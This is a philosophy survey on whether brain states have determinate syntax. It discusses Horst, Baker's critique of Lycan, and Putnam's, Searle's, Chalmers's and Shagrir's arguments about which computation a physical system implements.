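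Horst thinks the same is true of syntax. The letters "Fad" have an order but no syntax on an optician's chart. In English they spell a noun, while in predicate logic they form a sentence in which "F" is a predicate and "a" and "d" are its arguments. If syntax always depends on conventions like these, inner symbols can't explain how people come to have beliefs, because conventions consist partly of people's beliefs.

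Horst considers the objection that written and spoken symbols depend on convention only because people use them to communicate, and that inner symbols, which have no such use, need not depend on it. According to the objection, generalizing from written and spoken symbols to all symbols is like studying only red solids and concluding that being red always consists in reflecting light in a certain way, when light itself can be red. Horst replies that the critic needs an example of a symbol that does not depend on convention, and that inner sentences can't be the example because they are what the dispute is about.

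Computers don't provide an example either, in his view, because text in a computer's memory depends on a convention for encoding letters. Computer scientists also use "symbol" for any state with a certain functional role in a machine, but Horst considers this a separate, technical sense. He argues that a functional role is not enough for syntax, since everything has some functional description, even the water molecules in a bucket. A difference in role also doesn't always mean a difference in syntax. For example, English and French both have count nouns, though the rules for combining them with other words differ.

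The example of P and rho is convincing for letters, but less so for inner symbols. Fodor agreed that public languages are conventional, but denied that the language of thought is, and expected no more than an analogy between them. A physicalist can therefore accept Horst's account of ordinary symbols and use "symbol" in the technical sense for brain states. But she then can't use our familiarity with letters and words as evidence that brain states belong to definite symbol types. She also needs a stricter condition for being a symbol than having a functional description, because otherwise the water in the bucket would contain symbols too.

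### The dilemma for a reduction of content

A reductionist about content faces a difficulty whether or not the type of an inner symbol depends partly on its meaning.

Suppose that which symbol a brain state is a token of depends on what the state means. A reductionist might say that tokens of a certain inner symbol mean rain because rain causes them. She then has to specify which brain states are tokens of that symbol. If what they have in common is that they mean rain, her theory relies on the fact it was supposed to explain. She could try to define type and meaning together, as the Ramsey-Lewis method does for belief and desire. But she would then need a unique causal role for each symbol, and Aydede argues that we can't find such roles for more than a few people at a time.

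A non-reductive physicalist does not need to avoid this circle, since she denies that content can be reduced. But if she accepts that syntax depends on meaning, she can no longer use Field's account with only "means that" left undefined. If brain states are sentences only because they have meaning, the definition of believing\* already involves meaning.

Now suppose that syntax does not depend on meaning. Something non-semantic must then make two brain states tokens of one symbol. The reductionist's best plan is probably to sort each person's symbols separately, by physical form or by Fodor's test, then explain what those symbols mean and compare people only by the meanings. This avoids the circle and doesn't require the woman and the postman to share any type of neural state. But the facts about each head must still determine which physical differences matter. Any two tokens in a brain will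 differ in some of their effects, if only because they occur at different times or affect different cells, so applying Fodor's test requires counting some effects and disregarding others. For a computer, the designers' specification determines which effects to disregard. Nobody designed the brain, so the reductionist has to find physical facts that determine this.

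## Baker's argument that inner states lack determinate syntax

Even if the physical facts settle which of the woman's brain states are tokens of the same symbol, they may not settle which sentence each state is. William Lycan needs them to settle this too, because in *Judgement and Justification* (1988) he holds that to believe something is to store a representation structured like a sentence. Baker argues that Lycan fails to show that brain states have such a structure.

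### Lycan's sentencelike representations

Lycan compares a person to a company. The person's departments interpret the stimuli that reach the body and produce a response, and each department contains smaller ones with their own jobs. A psychologist describes these departments with a flowchart of the whole person, then a flowchart for each box in the first, and so on. The view is called *homuncular functionalism*, after the "homunculi", or little people, who would staff the departments.

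In a 1993 review of the book, Stich quotes Lycan's definition of belief within this picture. To believe occurrently that *p* (to have the belief actively in mind) is to have a storage-and-playback mechanism that holds, in a certain distinctive way, a representation whose structure is analogous to that of the sentence "*p*". The belief-box metaphor stands for this kind of storage. Devitt (1990), in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, shares this view and traces it to Wilfrid Sellars.

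Lycan calls the representations "sentencelike" because he thinks our psychological theory will describe them in the same sorts of terms that linguists use for the sentences of natural languages. He does not expect anyone to find nouns and verbs by looking at neurons, so his evidence for inner syntax is indirect. If the best theory of how people think assigns subjects, predicates and connectives to brain states, we have reason to believe that brain states have them.

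The theory must also assign the right sentence to each state, and Lycan has two accounts of what makes a sentence right. On the first, which he credits to Sellars, a state has the content that *p* if it plays approximately the same inferential role among the thinker's other states as "*p*" plays among our sentences. On the second, a state's content consists in its truth conditions, which depend on something like the causal history that connects a name with its bearer.

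Lycan applies both accounts to a puzzle. Jones sincerely says that Cicero was bald and Tully was not, unaware that the two names belong to one man. Jones believes a contradiction if we sort his inner sentences by their truth conditions, but not if we sort them by inferential role, because his two inner names lead him to different conclusions. Lycan thinks that our reports of belief can follow either method, so the report about Jones is ambiguous.

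Devitt agrees that Jones is perfectly rational but denies that ordinary reports ever sort beliefs by inferential role alone. Suppose someone reports that Tom believes that Bruce is a philosopher. Tom has never heard of the Bruce the speaker means, but he believes this of another man with the same name. The report is false, although it correctly describes the role of the belief in Tom's thinking.

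### The argument reconstructed

In *Content and causation*, a chapter of her book *Explaining Attitudes*, Baker (1995) considers Lycan's proposal alongside theories by Fodor and Fred Dretske. She calls assigning content to brain states a purely technical problem, but one that must be solved if beliefs are what the Standard View takes them to be. She concludes that all three proposals have technical difficulties "that seem insoluble". Lycan's task is to show that brain states are syntactically structured.

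The premises below are a reconstruction of how that task runs into difficulty, and neither their wording nor their order is Baker's:

1. On Lycan's account, someone believes that *p* only if a state of her brain has a structure analogous to that of the sentence "*p*".
2. A physical state has the structure of a sentence only relative to an interpretation scheme, which maps physical states to sentences.
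3. If one scheme fits a set of brain states and their causal relations, so do others that assign sentences with different structures.
4. No fact that we can state without intentional or semantic terms selects one of these schemes.
5. So no such fact gives a brain state the structure of one sentence rather than another.
6. So Lycan's account does not provide a non-semantic condition for believing that *p*.

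Baker's argument is compatible with every neuron being in a definite state and every transition between states following a strict law. It differs from Kripke's argument, which is about meaning.

No known reply from Lycan addresses an argument of this kind. In *Practical realism defended* (2001), Baker answers critics of her book on topics such as the causal role of the attitudes and the constraints on causal explanation, but not inner syntax. Von Eckardt and Poland's argument in defense of the Standard View is also about causal explanation. The answers considered here are therefore ones that a reductionist could give, and some come from work that predates Baker's book.

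### Five states and two schemes

Imagine a small system in the woman's brain with five possible states, A to E. Several of them can occur at once, and their causal relations are as follows:

- A and B together cause C.
- A and D together cause E.
- B and E never occur together, and neither do C and D.

Here are two schemes for reading these states as sentences.

| State | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
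| A | If it is raining, the match is off. | It is dry or the match is off. |
| B | It is raining. | It is not dry. |
| C | The match is off. | The match is off. |
| D | The match is not off. | The match is not off. |
| E | It is not raining. | It is dry. |

Both schemes turn every causal transition into a valid inference. On Scheme 1, the step from A and B to C has the form "if P then Q; P; so Q", and the step from A and D to E has the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". On Scheme 2, each step goes from an "or" sentence and the denial of one side to the other side. On both schemes, the states that never occur together contradict each other.

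The two schemes nonetheless assign different structures to the same states. State B is a simple sentence on Scheme 1 and a negation on Scheme 2, and state E is the reverse. State A contains "if" on one scheme and "or" on the other.

Suppose that "dry" is a simple inner word that applies exactly when it is not raining, and that an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, as in elementary logic. Each state then has the same truth conditions on both schemes, so the schemes differ only in syntax.

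We could also replace "off" with "on", so that C becomes "The match is not on" and D becomes "The match is on". This choice is independent of the choice between "raining" and "dry", so there are now four schemes. Each new pair of opposites doubles the number, so a thinker with *n* pairs has 2ⁿ schemes, and one with twenty pairs has more than a million.

### What relativity to a scheme implies

Someone might accept the second premise but deny that it poses a problem. A temperature has a number only relative to a scale. The same afternoon is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but there is still a fact about how warm it is. Both scales preserve which of two days is warmer and how the differences between days compare, and these are the facts that matter to a physicist.

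The comparison shows that the second premise alone cannot support the conclusion. If every scheme that fits the woman's brain agreed about everything a theory of belief needs, relativity to a scheme would be as harmless as relativity to a scale. Baker's argument therefore depends on what the rival schemes disagree about and whether anything determines which one is correct.

A reductionist could also reject the premise by identifying the syntax of brain states with the arrangement of their physical parts, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. But the physical arrangement alone does not determine which cells count as words. Some cells may only supply energy to the others, and a group that works together may count as one word or as three. The reductionist still needs a rule for deciding this, and such a rule amounts to an interpretation scheme.

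### Whether causal role selects a scheme

Lycan relies on inferential role, but this cannot decide between the two schemes in the example because they share the same internal transitions. Comparing B with our English sentences does not help either, because we would infer "The match is off" from "It is not dry" as readily as from "It is raining", given a suitable second premise.

The word "approximately" in Lycan's account leaves more room for interpretation. He allows that the departments of a person have their own beliefs, so part of the visual system might have beliefs about texture gradients, the changes in visible texture that indicate distance. In his review, Stich points out that our few thoughts about texture gradients are connected with thoughts about everything else. If Stich's gradients changed radically, his depth perception would suffer, he would no longer drive safely, and he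 would get to the theatre in New York less often. No state of the visual system has a role like this. Stich says he would welcome more detail about how similar the roles have to be. Without it, several English sentences could match one state equally well.

The 1989 article *Beliefs and sentences in the head* argues explicitly that causal role is enough to establish syntax. To identify what someone believes, we have to match the causal relations among her belief states with inferences in a natural language. According to the article, a successful match justifies us in regarding the causal relations as inferences, which are transformations of syntax. Only things with syntactic structure can enter into inferences, so beliefs have syntactic structure. Since beliefs are also brain states, they are sentences in the brain.

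Scheme 1 and Scheme 2 both match successfully, so the argument does not establish which sentences the woman's states are. Its claim that only structured things can stand in such relations is also doubtful. We could build the five-state system from five lamps and some wiring, with A and B together switching on C. A lamp has no part that corresponds to "not" or "raining". A third scheme could treat each lamp as a symbol with no internal structure and list the transitions one by one.

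A reductionist can reply that no list would be long enough for a human thinker, who has to build indefinitely many thoughts from a limited stock of parts. This is a good reason to expect some kind of structure, but it does not favor either of the first two schemes over the other, because a language with the simple word "dry" can express indefinitely many thoughts just as well as one with the simple word "raining".

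### Adding the causes outside the head

The internal transitions also fit schemes unrelated to the actual weather. We could replace rain with snow, and the match with the school's being open or shut, and every inference would remain valid. The reductionist can answer this apparent support for Baker straightforwardly, because rain on the woman's face causes B and snow does not.

Devitt's criticism of Lycan allows for this answer. Devitt distinguishes a representation's *inferential* properties, which it has solely through its relations to other representations, from its wider *functional* properties, which include its relations to sensory inputs. He thinks that explaining behaviour requires the wider set, and that Lycan meant "functional" when he wrote "inferential". Once we count inputs, the schemes about snow no longer fit.

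Inputs do not rule out Scheme 2. If rain causes B, then on both schemes it causes a state that is true when it rains, since "It is not dry" is as accurate a response to rain as "It is raining". Outputs do not rule it out either, because a thinker who wants to keep dry has equally good reason to take an umbrella on either reading.

This result supports the third premise, but only for schemes that differ in a limited way, since the surviving rivals all assign each state the same truth conditions. To show that B might equally well be a sentence about snow or about the Pope, a critic would need an argument about meaning rather than syntax.

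In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Stich argues that sorting beliefs by their causal roles inside the thinker does not capture the ordinary notion of belief. The case of Tom and the two Bruces supports his conclusion. But a reductionist can accept it, because she can use causal role for syntax and something else for reference. Lycan's two accounts of content allow such a division.

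### Looking for parts that work alike

So far the example has treated states A to E as wholes, but a reductionist will want to examine their parts. Suppose neuroscientists find that D and E contain a component, *k*, that B and C lack. Apart from *k*, E is just like B, and D is just like C. Suppose too that an injury that destroys *k* deprives the woman of D and E but leaves B and C intact.

On Scheme 1, this makes sense because D and E are the two negations, *k* is the inner word "not", and the injury has destroyed that word. On Scheme 2, the woman has lost one negation, "The match is not off", but kept another, "It is not dry". She has also lost "It is dry", which has no word in common with "The match is not off" that would explain why the two thoughts disappeared together.

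This is a serious challenge to the fourth premise, because we described *k* and its effects without semantic terms, and they gave us reason to prefer one scheme over the other. The evidence need not come from injuries. Two states that share a part might take a similar time to arise, or one drug might interfere with both. Whether human brains have such parts is an empirical question that a table of invented states cannot settle.

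Baker's defender can still try a scheme that reverses the marking. Suppose the *absence* of *k* is the inner sign for "not", and the simple words are "dry" and "on". Then B is "It is not dry", C is "The match is not on", D is "The match is on" and E is "It is dry". State A can be "If it is not dry, the match is not on". All the inferences are valid again, and the scheme also explains the injury. It has destroyed the part that distinguishes plain sentences from negated ones, so only negated ones remain.

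In ordinary notation, an absence often counts as a sign. The plural of "sheep" has no ending, and a blank between two printed words marks where one ends. So we can't reject the reversed scheme just because no mark in it stands for "not".

A richer system gives the reductionist more reason to reject the reversed scheme. Someone who can think "It is raining" and "It is not raining" can presumably also think "It is not the case that it is not raining". If *k* is the word for "not", she does so by adding a second *k*. An absence cannot occur twice in the same place, so the reversed scheme needs a special rule for states with two tokens of *k*, and another for states with three. Such a mapping always exists, because we can list any assignment of sentences to states. But it will look more and more contrived as she becomes able to think more thoughts.

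The dispute then depends on whether a scheme can be correct because it is less contrived. The original example shows that simplicity is an unclear standard. Scheme 1 needs two rules of inference for its two transitions, whereas Scheme 2 covers both with one, so counting rules favours Scheme 2, even though the facts about *k* count against it. A reductionist would have to say which kind of simplicity matters, and why it indicates the syntax a brain really has rather than the one we find easiest to write down. Lewis's defenders face the same difficulty with plus and quus, though there it concerns functions rather than sentences.

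Linguists' theories raise the same issue. On one popular interpretation, a theory of a speaker's language describes her brain at a high level of abstraction, so the way the theory derives its results has to match the brain's structure. *Linguistic Structure and the Brain* (2007) argues that an objection Crispin Wright made to Gareth Evans over this idea in the 1980s still has force, despite later replies by Martin Davies and, indirectly, Christopher Peacocke.

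The reductionist's position is stronger than the word "insoluble" suggests. If the woman's states have reusable parts, each with its own distinctive causes and effects, most of the million schemes will misdescribe which states share a part. The fourth premise is true only if we don't count such facts, together with some standard of simplicity, as selecting a scheme. But Lycan cannot assume that the right kind of parts exist. A psychological theory that describes the woman's thoughts in linguists' terms might predict everything she does without settling which parts, if any, her brain uses.

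### How trivial the remaining differences are

The reductionist might also say that the surviving schemes are just different notations. In both the first scheme and its reversal, B and E are opposites, C and D are opposites, and the members of each pair differ by the same component. The schemes differ only in which member of a pair is written with a "not".

Whether this is trivial depends on what a theorist wants from syntax. Jones believes that Cicero was bald and Tully was not, and explaining this requires two distinct inner names with different effects on his thinking. A scheme that gave both names the same spelling would imply that one sentence both leads him to a conclusion and fails to, in otherwise identical circumstances. Every scheme that fits Jones's transitions between thoughts therefore keeps the names distinct, so the indeterminacy does not affect Lycan's solution to the puzzle.

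Lycan's definition of belief is more vulnerable to this argument because it requires a structure analogous to that of the sentence in the that-clause. "It is raining" contains no negation, while "It is not dry" contains one. If there is no fact about which of these B resembles, there is also no fact about whether the woman in state B meets his condition for believing that it is raining. Yet we are confident that she believes this, and hardly anyone would doubt it on the ground that her brain might lack a simple word for rain.

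He could loosen "analogous", so that a state need only share with the sentence whatever all the acceptable schemes have in common. Devitt mentions a suggestion in Lycan's book, made for another reason, that psychologists may need a new way to report beliefs, in "some appropriately neutral syntactic code". Such a code would suit this purpose because it could record that B and E are opposites, and that A together with B leads to C, without choosing between "raining" and "not dry".

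The code would then describe less than a sentence, because it would specify a network of related states but leave out part of what makes a grammar a grammar, such as which expressions are simple and which are complex. That may be enough to predict what someone will think next, but it is not enough to support the claim that people reason as they do *because* their thoughts have the grammar of particular sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes the language of thought as "species-wide", and this claim would also be somewhat weaker. If the grammar of one person's thoughts is open to choice, two people share a grammar only relative to a choice made for each of them.

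### Letting content select the syntax

Another proposal reverses the order of explanation. We start with a theory that specifies, without semantic terms, what whole brain states represent. Then we adopt the scheme that assigns each state a sentence with that content. If state B represents rain, for example, the scheme can't assign it "It is snowing."

This doesn't distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not dry" if the theory assigns truth conditions, because the two sentences have the same truth conditions. The theorist could try to assign finer contents, so that the thought that it is raining differs from the thought that it is not dry. But a causal theory ties contents to conditions in the world, and in this example raining and not being dry are the same condition, so no cause could be present in one and absent in the other.

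Some theories of content also apply to inner sentences only after something has divided them into terms. The usual causal-historical theories are an example. As Stich describes them, someone introduces a term while in perceptual contact with an example of what it denotes, and others then pick it up and pass it on. Stich finds it hard to see how this account would apply to the symbols used by a person's subsystems, since no one in the visual system introduces terms by naming things.

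If thoughts are fine-grained enough, a non-reductive physicalist can say that the irreducible fact that the woman thinks that it is raining, rather than that it is not dry, could itself select Scheme 1. Lycan, as the argument interprets him, cannot say this. The fourth premise would then be true, but her inner states would still have determinate syntax. To conclude that they have none, Baker's defender would also need the premise that only non-semantic facts could select a scheme. Reductionists accept that premise because they want to build content out of syntax and causes, but non-reductive physicalists need not.

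But this option makes syntax a consequence of what people think, so syntax cannot help explain how they are able to think it. In *Structuring Thought*, Gifford (2016) instead sorts inner symbols by their formal features, independently of meaning, and holds that realism about content does not depend on a naturalistic theory of meaning. This lets syntax keep its explanatory role without reducing content. It also leaves Gifford in the same position as Lycan on the fourth premise, because formal features alone must select the scheme.

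### Inner sentences and belief

An eliminativist might extend the argument by adding that if there are beliefs, they are sentences in the brain. Since nothing in the brain is determinately one sentence rather than another, it would follow that there are no beliefs. Baker accepts neither this conclusion nor the claim that beliefs must be sentences in the brain. We could just as well start from the fact that the woman believes that it is raining. If no state of her brain is determinately the sentence "It is raining", then believing that it is raining does not require such a state.

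The argument does not refute the whole of the Standard View either. In a later formulation by Baker, which Gall quotes, the view requires only that someone who believes that *p* has some neural token with the content that *p*. This formulation does not mention syntax. A neural state could have content as a whole, as a fuel gauge can indicate a half-full tank without containing a word for "fuel". Dretske's account of belief as a kind of indication does not require a language of thought, so Baker has to criticise it on other grounds.

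Theorists who abandon inner sentences give up the mechanical explanation of valid reasoning that made the language of thought attractive, and they need another account of how a finite brain can have indefinitely many thoughts. They lose less if the argument succeeds only against a *unique* grammar, because each scheme that fits makes the woman's transitions valid and describes reusable parts.

For a non-reductive physicalist who follows Field, the argument affects the half of his account that she hoped to define, believing\*, which was a relation to an inner sentence. If several schemes fit equally well, she can say which sentence someone believes\* only relative to one of them. She might accept this and adjust "means that" to match the scheme, so that B means that it is raining whether we write it with or without a "not". Or she could stop dividing belief into a sentence and its meaning,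 and attribute the content directly to the state. Either way, B can keep its functional role, since rain still causes it and, together with A, it still causes C.

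## Whether physics fixes which computation a system performs

The rival schemes for reading the woman's brain states all respect the causal relations among them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Putnam and John Searle went much further, arguing that under a suitable description even a rock or a wall performs the computations that a human brain performs. They were attacking the view that a system has a mind because of the computations it performs. If everything performs every computation, that view can't explain why brains have minds and rocks, as both philosophers accepted, do not.

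### Putnam's rock

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for which state comes next. The simplest kind takes no input, so its next state depends only on its current one. A physical system *implements* an automaton when we can match the system's states with the automaton's states so that the physical changes follow the rules. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every automaton without input.

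Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. Radiation and gravity from outside act on the rock all the time, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. We divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the state of being in any of the total states that the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ the same for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these seven states do not overlap.
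3. We choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between A and B.
4. We define physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and physical state *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. For seven minutes the rock alternates between *a* and *b*, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. So the rock implements the automaton.

If we group the same seven states differently, the rock implements a different automaton:

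| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Putnam also argued that *a* causes *b*, because someone who knew all the outside influences on the rock could calculate the second state from the first.

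Putnam then extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs. A rock doesn't give the right outputs, but he claimed that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with that pattern. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and outputs zero either way. Functionalists want to say that these machines perform different computations. If Putnam is right, each machine performs both, and functionalism turns into behaviourism.

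### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), an address that first appeared in 1990, Searle claims that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He gives no proof, but according to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Jack Copeland later supplied one, which assumes that the computer's registers, where it stores numbers, can be in different parts of the wall at different times. Copeland himself thinks the result shows that such a loose notion of implementation is flawed.

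Searle cares more about why such descriptions are possible than about the wall. We classify something as a carburettor by its physical effects, but as a computer if we can treat some of its states as 0s and 1s, so trained pigeons could make up a computer but not a carburettor. Searle concludes that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because a physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who assigns it that role. Similarly, an object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only if someone used or regarded it as one. He considers the language of thought hypothesis incoherent because something is a sentence only relative to a user, so nobody could discover unknown sentences in the head.

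Lycan's picture of a person as a hierarchy of departments suggests a reply, and Searle considers a general form of it. A machine might multiply six by eight by adding sixes, and add sixes by converting them to binary and then printing and erasing 0s and 1s. The tasks at the bottom of the hierarchy are so simple that they don't require an intelligent department. Searle answers that dividing a task into simpler ones doesn't remove the need for someone to interpret the results, because we still need to know what makes the events at the bottom operations on 0s and 1s.

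Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation, one requiring causal relations among a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thinks syntax would still depend on an observer.

### Chalmers's conditions on implementation

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the automaton with only one run of the rock. The rock went from *a* to *b* in the conditions that day, but if a passing cloud had cooled it, it might have gone into some other state. An automaton also has rules for states that it doesn't enter on a given run. Chalmers therefore requires the transitions to support *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If a rule takes the automaton from C to D, some state of the rock must correspond to C, and if the rock were in that state, however it got there, it would go into one that corresponds to D.

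This condition excludes Putnam's mapping, but Chalmers shows that a rock containing a clock and a dial can meet it. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We match the clock's states with the automaton's run from state A when the dial is at 1, with its run from state C when the dial is at 2, and so on until we have covered every state. All the transitions are then reliable, so anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

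Inputs make this harder, because the automaton's next state has to depend on the input and the clock's does not. But a system that keeps a record of its inputs avoids this problem, because every possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and we can match each of these states with the one the automaton would reach after the same inputs. If the machine that always outputs zero had a dial and a record of this kind, it would count as testing for primes.

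Chalmers's solution uses automata whose states have parts, which he calls *combinatorial-state automata*. The squares of a Turing machine's tape are parts in this sense. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of the parts' states.

This excludes the trick with the record. Suppose three regions each keep their own record of the inputs. We can then combine a first region that has recorded one history with second and third regions that have recorded another. The next state of the automaton's first part usually depends on all three parts, but the first region just adds the latest input to its own record, whatever the other two contain. It therefore ends up in the wrong state for most combinations.

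For complex automata with parts, then, the conditions exclude Putnam's original mapping, the clock and dial, and the record of inputs. Every object still trivially implements an automaton with a single state. The conditions also fail to exclude false implementations in which every region records the previous states of *all* the regions, which would avoid the problem about combinations. A system with three regions would then treble in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. No real system grows like this, but Chalmers thinks a correct account should exclude even a merely possible system that did. He suggests that a single uniform mechanism should underlie each transition, but admits that he can't say precisely what this means. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory keeps moving the same item from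 place to place.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker result than Putnam's. Over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Whether this causes trouble depends on what the automaton is supposed to explain. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's question of whether blocking a connection that is idle at the time could change someone's conscious experience. It is hard to see how it could, even though blocking the connection makes some counterfactuals false. But counterfactuals matter to belief in a way that they may not matter to experience. A woman who believes it is raining would take her umbrella if she went out, and this is true even if she stays at home all day. A rock that matches the trace of her brain states has no such dispositions.

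Chalmers's conditions also answer Searle's claim about the wall, which lacks the causal organisation of Wordstar. They don't obviously answer his claim about syntax. Searle could accept that a brain has the organisation Chalmers describes but say that it counts as syntax only because someone interprets it that way, just as an object with the shape of a chair counts as a chair only because people treat it as one. This part of the dispute is largely about the word "syntax", as was the dispute over Crane's railway. A physicalist can give up the word and insist that the organisation exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

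Shagrir has a better reason to think that computing requires more than causal organisation. Certain magnetic materials have the same abstract causal structure as a type of neural network. One such network finds ways to place queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Physicists describe the network and the magnet with the same mathematics, but only the network counts as computing.

### One gate with two readings

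Chalmers agrees that most systems implement more than one automaton, but thinks this is harmless because which ones they implement is an objective matter. Shagrir accepts that implementation is objective but argues that this doesn't settle which computation a system performs.

His main example is an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Each can be low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat the gate as a logical device, we have to group the three voltage levels into two digits. In the table, the first reading counts only high as 1, and the second counts both middle and high as 1. The table needs only six rows because swapping the inputs never changes the output.

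| Inputs | Output | Only high is 1 | Middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. On the second, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate.

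Neither reading relies on groupings like Putnam's. In both, the transitions are causal and reliable, they hold for every combination of inputs, and each digit corresponds to a continuous range of voltages. Some of Chalmers's critics want him to also require that the physical states we group together resemble one another, and both readings meet that condition too.

Even a gate with only two voltage levels can be read in two ways. Fresco and Miłkowski point out in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) that an ordinary AND gate can just as well compute OR. The gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, which is AND if high counts as 1 and low as 0. If high instead counts as 0 and low as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which is OR. These two readings group the voltages in the same way and only swap the labels, whereas the readings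 of Shagrir's gate group the voltages differently.

This disagreement can matter even when both readings give the same logical function. Shagrir describes another gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate whether the middle level counts as 0 or as 1. But when both inputs are at the middle level, it takes two 0s to a 0 on the first reading and two 1s to a 1 on the second. If 1 stands for "true", the inputs and output are all false on the first reading and all true on the second. By contrast, in the five-state example that illustrated Baker's argument, both schemes gave every state the same truth conditions.

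The problem persists in larger circuits. Shagrir pairs his first gate with one whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the second gate computes "exactly one of the two", and together the gates add binary digits. Two 1s, for example, give 1 and 0, which is two in binary. If middle also counts as 1, both gates compute OR and the circuit doesn't add. Shagrir cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that, in a circuit with five or more such gates, the chance of the two readings being logically equivalent is close to nil.

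He doesn't claim that every system is like this, and engineers have little reason to build such gates. But they seem physically possible, and Chalmers's conditions don't rule out a brain that contains them.

### Refusing to choose

Some philosophers deny that we have to choose between AND and OR. Joe Dewhurst holds that the device's computational identity consists in how its parts respond to particular voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo finds this too specific, since a device that worked with other voltages could then never perform the same computation. He identifies the computation with the pattern alone, that is, with three kinds of state and a rule for combining them. Both allow that we may also call the device an AND gate or an OR gate, but they think doing so adds nothing to the description of its computation.

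Shagrir objects that they count too many devices as different. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by using AND, and years later someone finds that a few of them also respond to a middle voltage. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors compute the same thing, and would ignore a difference that plays no part in what they do. Coelho Mollo accepts that those few compute something different, because a device with three stable states can do more than a device with two.

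Explanations in cognitive science tend to support Shagrir, since cognitive scientists often cite the particular function a system computes and ignore its finer structure. But even if Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo are right about computation, their view is little help to a language-of-thought theorist, who needs the woman's brain to contain a symbol for "and" rather than "or". A pattern that fits both equally well doesn't provide one.

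### Looking beyond the device

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the gate may be needed to determine which function it computes, but denies that this has to be content. On his *mechanistic* account, the correct grouping of voltages depends on what the parts of the larger mechanism do and how they fit together. *Miscomputing Individualistically* gives a simple case. If differences among inputs at or below five volts do not affect a system's outputs, all those inputs are the same digit for that system.

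The output of Shagrir's gate does vary, so we have to look at what the output affects. Suppose it controls an arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is middle or low. Middle and low outputs then have the same effect, which favours AND. Shagrir replies with a different arm, which makes a large movement when the output is high, a medium movement when it is middle and none when it is low. The gate computes AND if only large movements count as moving the arm, but OR if medium ones count too, so the question about how to group the voltages arises again for the movements.

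Piccinini's answer still works wherever the next part of the mechanism is unaffected by one of the differences, as the first arm was. Shagrir's second arm shows only that this isn't guaranteed. A brain that controls its muscles in a graded way may well resemble the second arm.

We could also consider effects on the environment. If the large movement reaches an apple and the medium one falls short, that would favour AND again. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* defends a strategy of this kind, based on what a system is *for*, as a heart is for pumping blood. The relevant function may involve things outside the system, but it should be the nearest one available, and the system's states need not represent anything. Shagrir doesn't rule out that functions this wide could settle every case, but he says nobody should assume it in advance.

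His caution seems justified, because one movement can be useful in several ways. Suppose the medium movement misses the apple but shakes the branch, so another apple falls. The gate computes AND if the arm is for *reaching* apples, since only the large movement succeeds, but OR if the arm is for *getting* apples, since both movements succeed. Evolutionary history may not settle what the arm is for, because both effects may have helped the creature's ancestors survive.

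In Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the same gate explains one system's success when described as an OR gate and another's when described as an AND gate. Since the gate is physically the same in both systems, he argues that facts outside it determine which function it computes, and he proposes that these are facts about content. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Frances Egan agrees that external facts matter, but says they are causal facts about how a difference in voltage at the sensors affects behaviour. In her view, content is a "gloss" that we may add to the causal account, and it doesn't determine what the device computes. Egan is right that the external facts need not be facts about meaning. But the arm with three kinds of movement is a problem for her too, because both groupings fit even a complete list of its causes and effects.

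### Letting content decide

Shagrir's own argument is this:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. Which of these counts as the computation it performs can vary with the system's task or surroundings.
3. So something besides the fact that the system implements them must select one.
4. What selects it is, at least partly, the content of the system's states.
5. So which computation a system performs depends partly on content.

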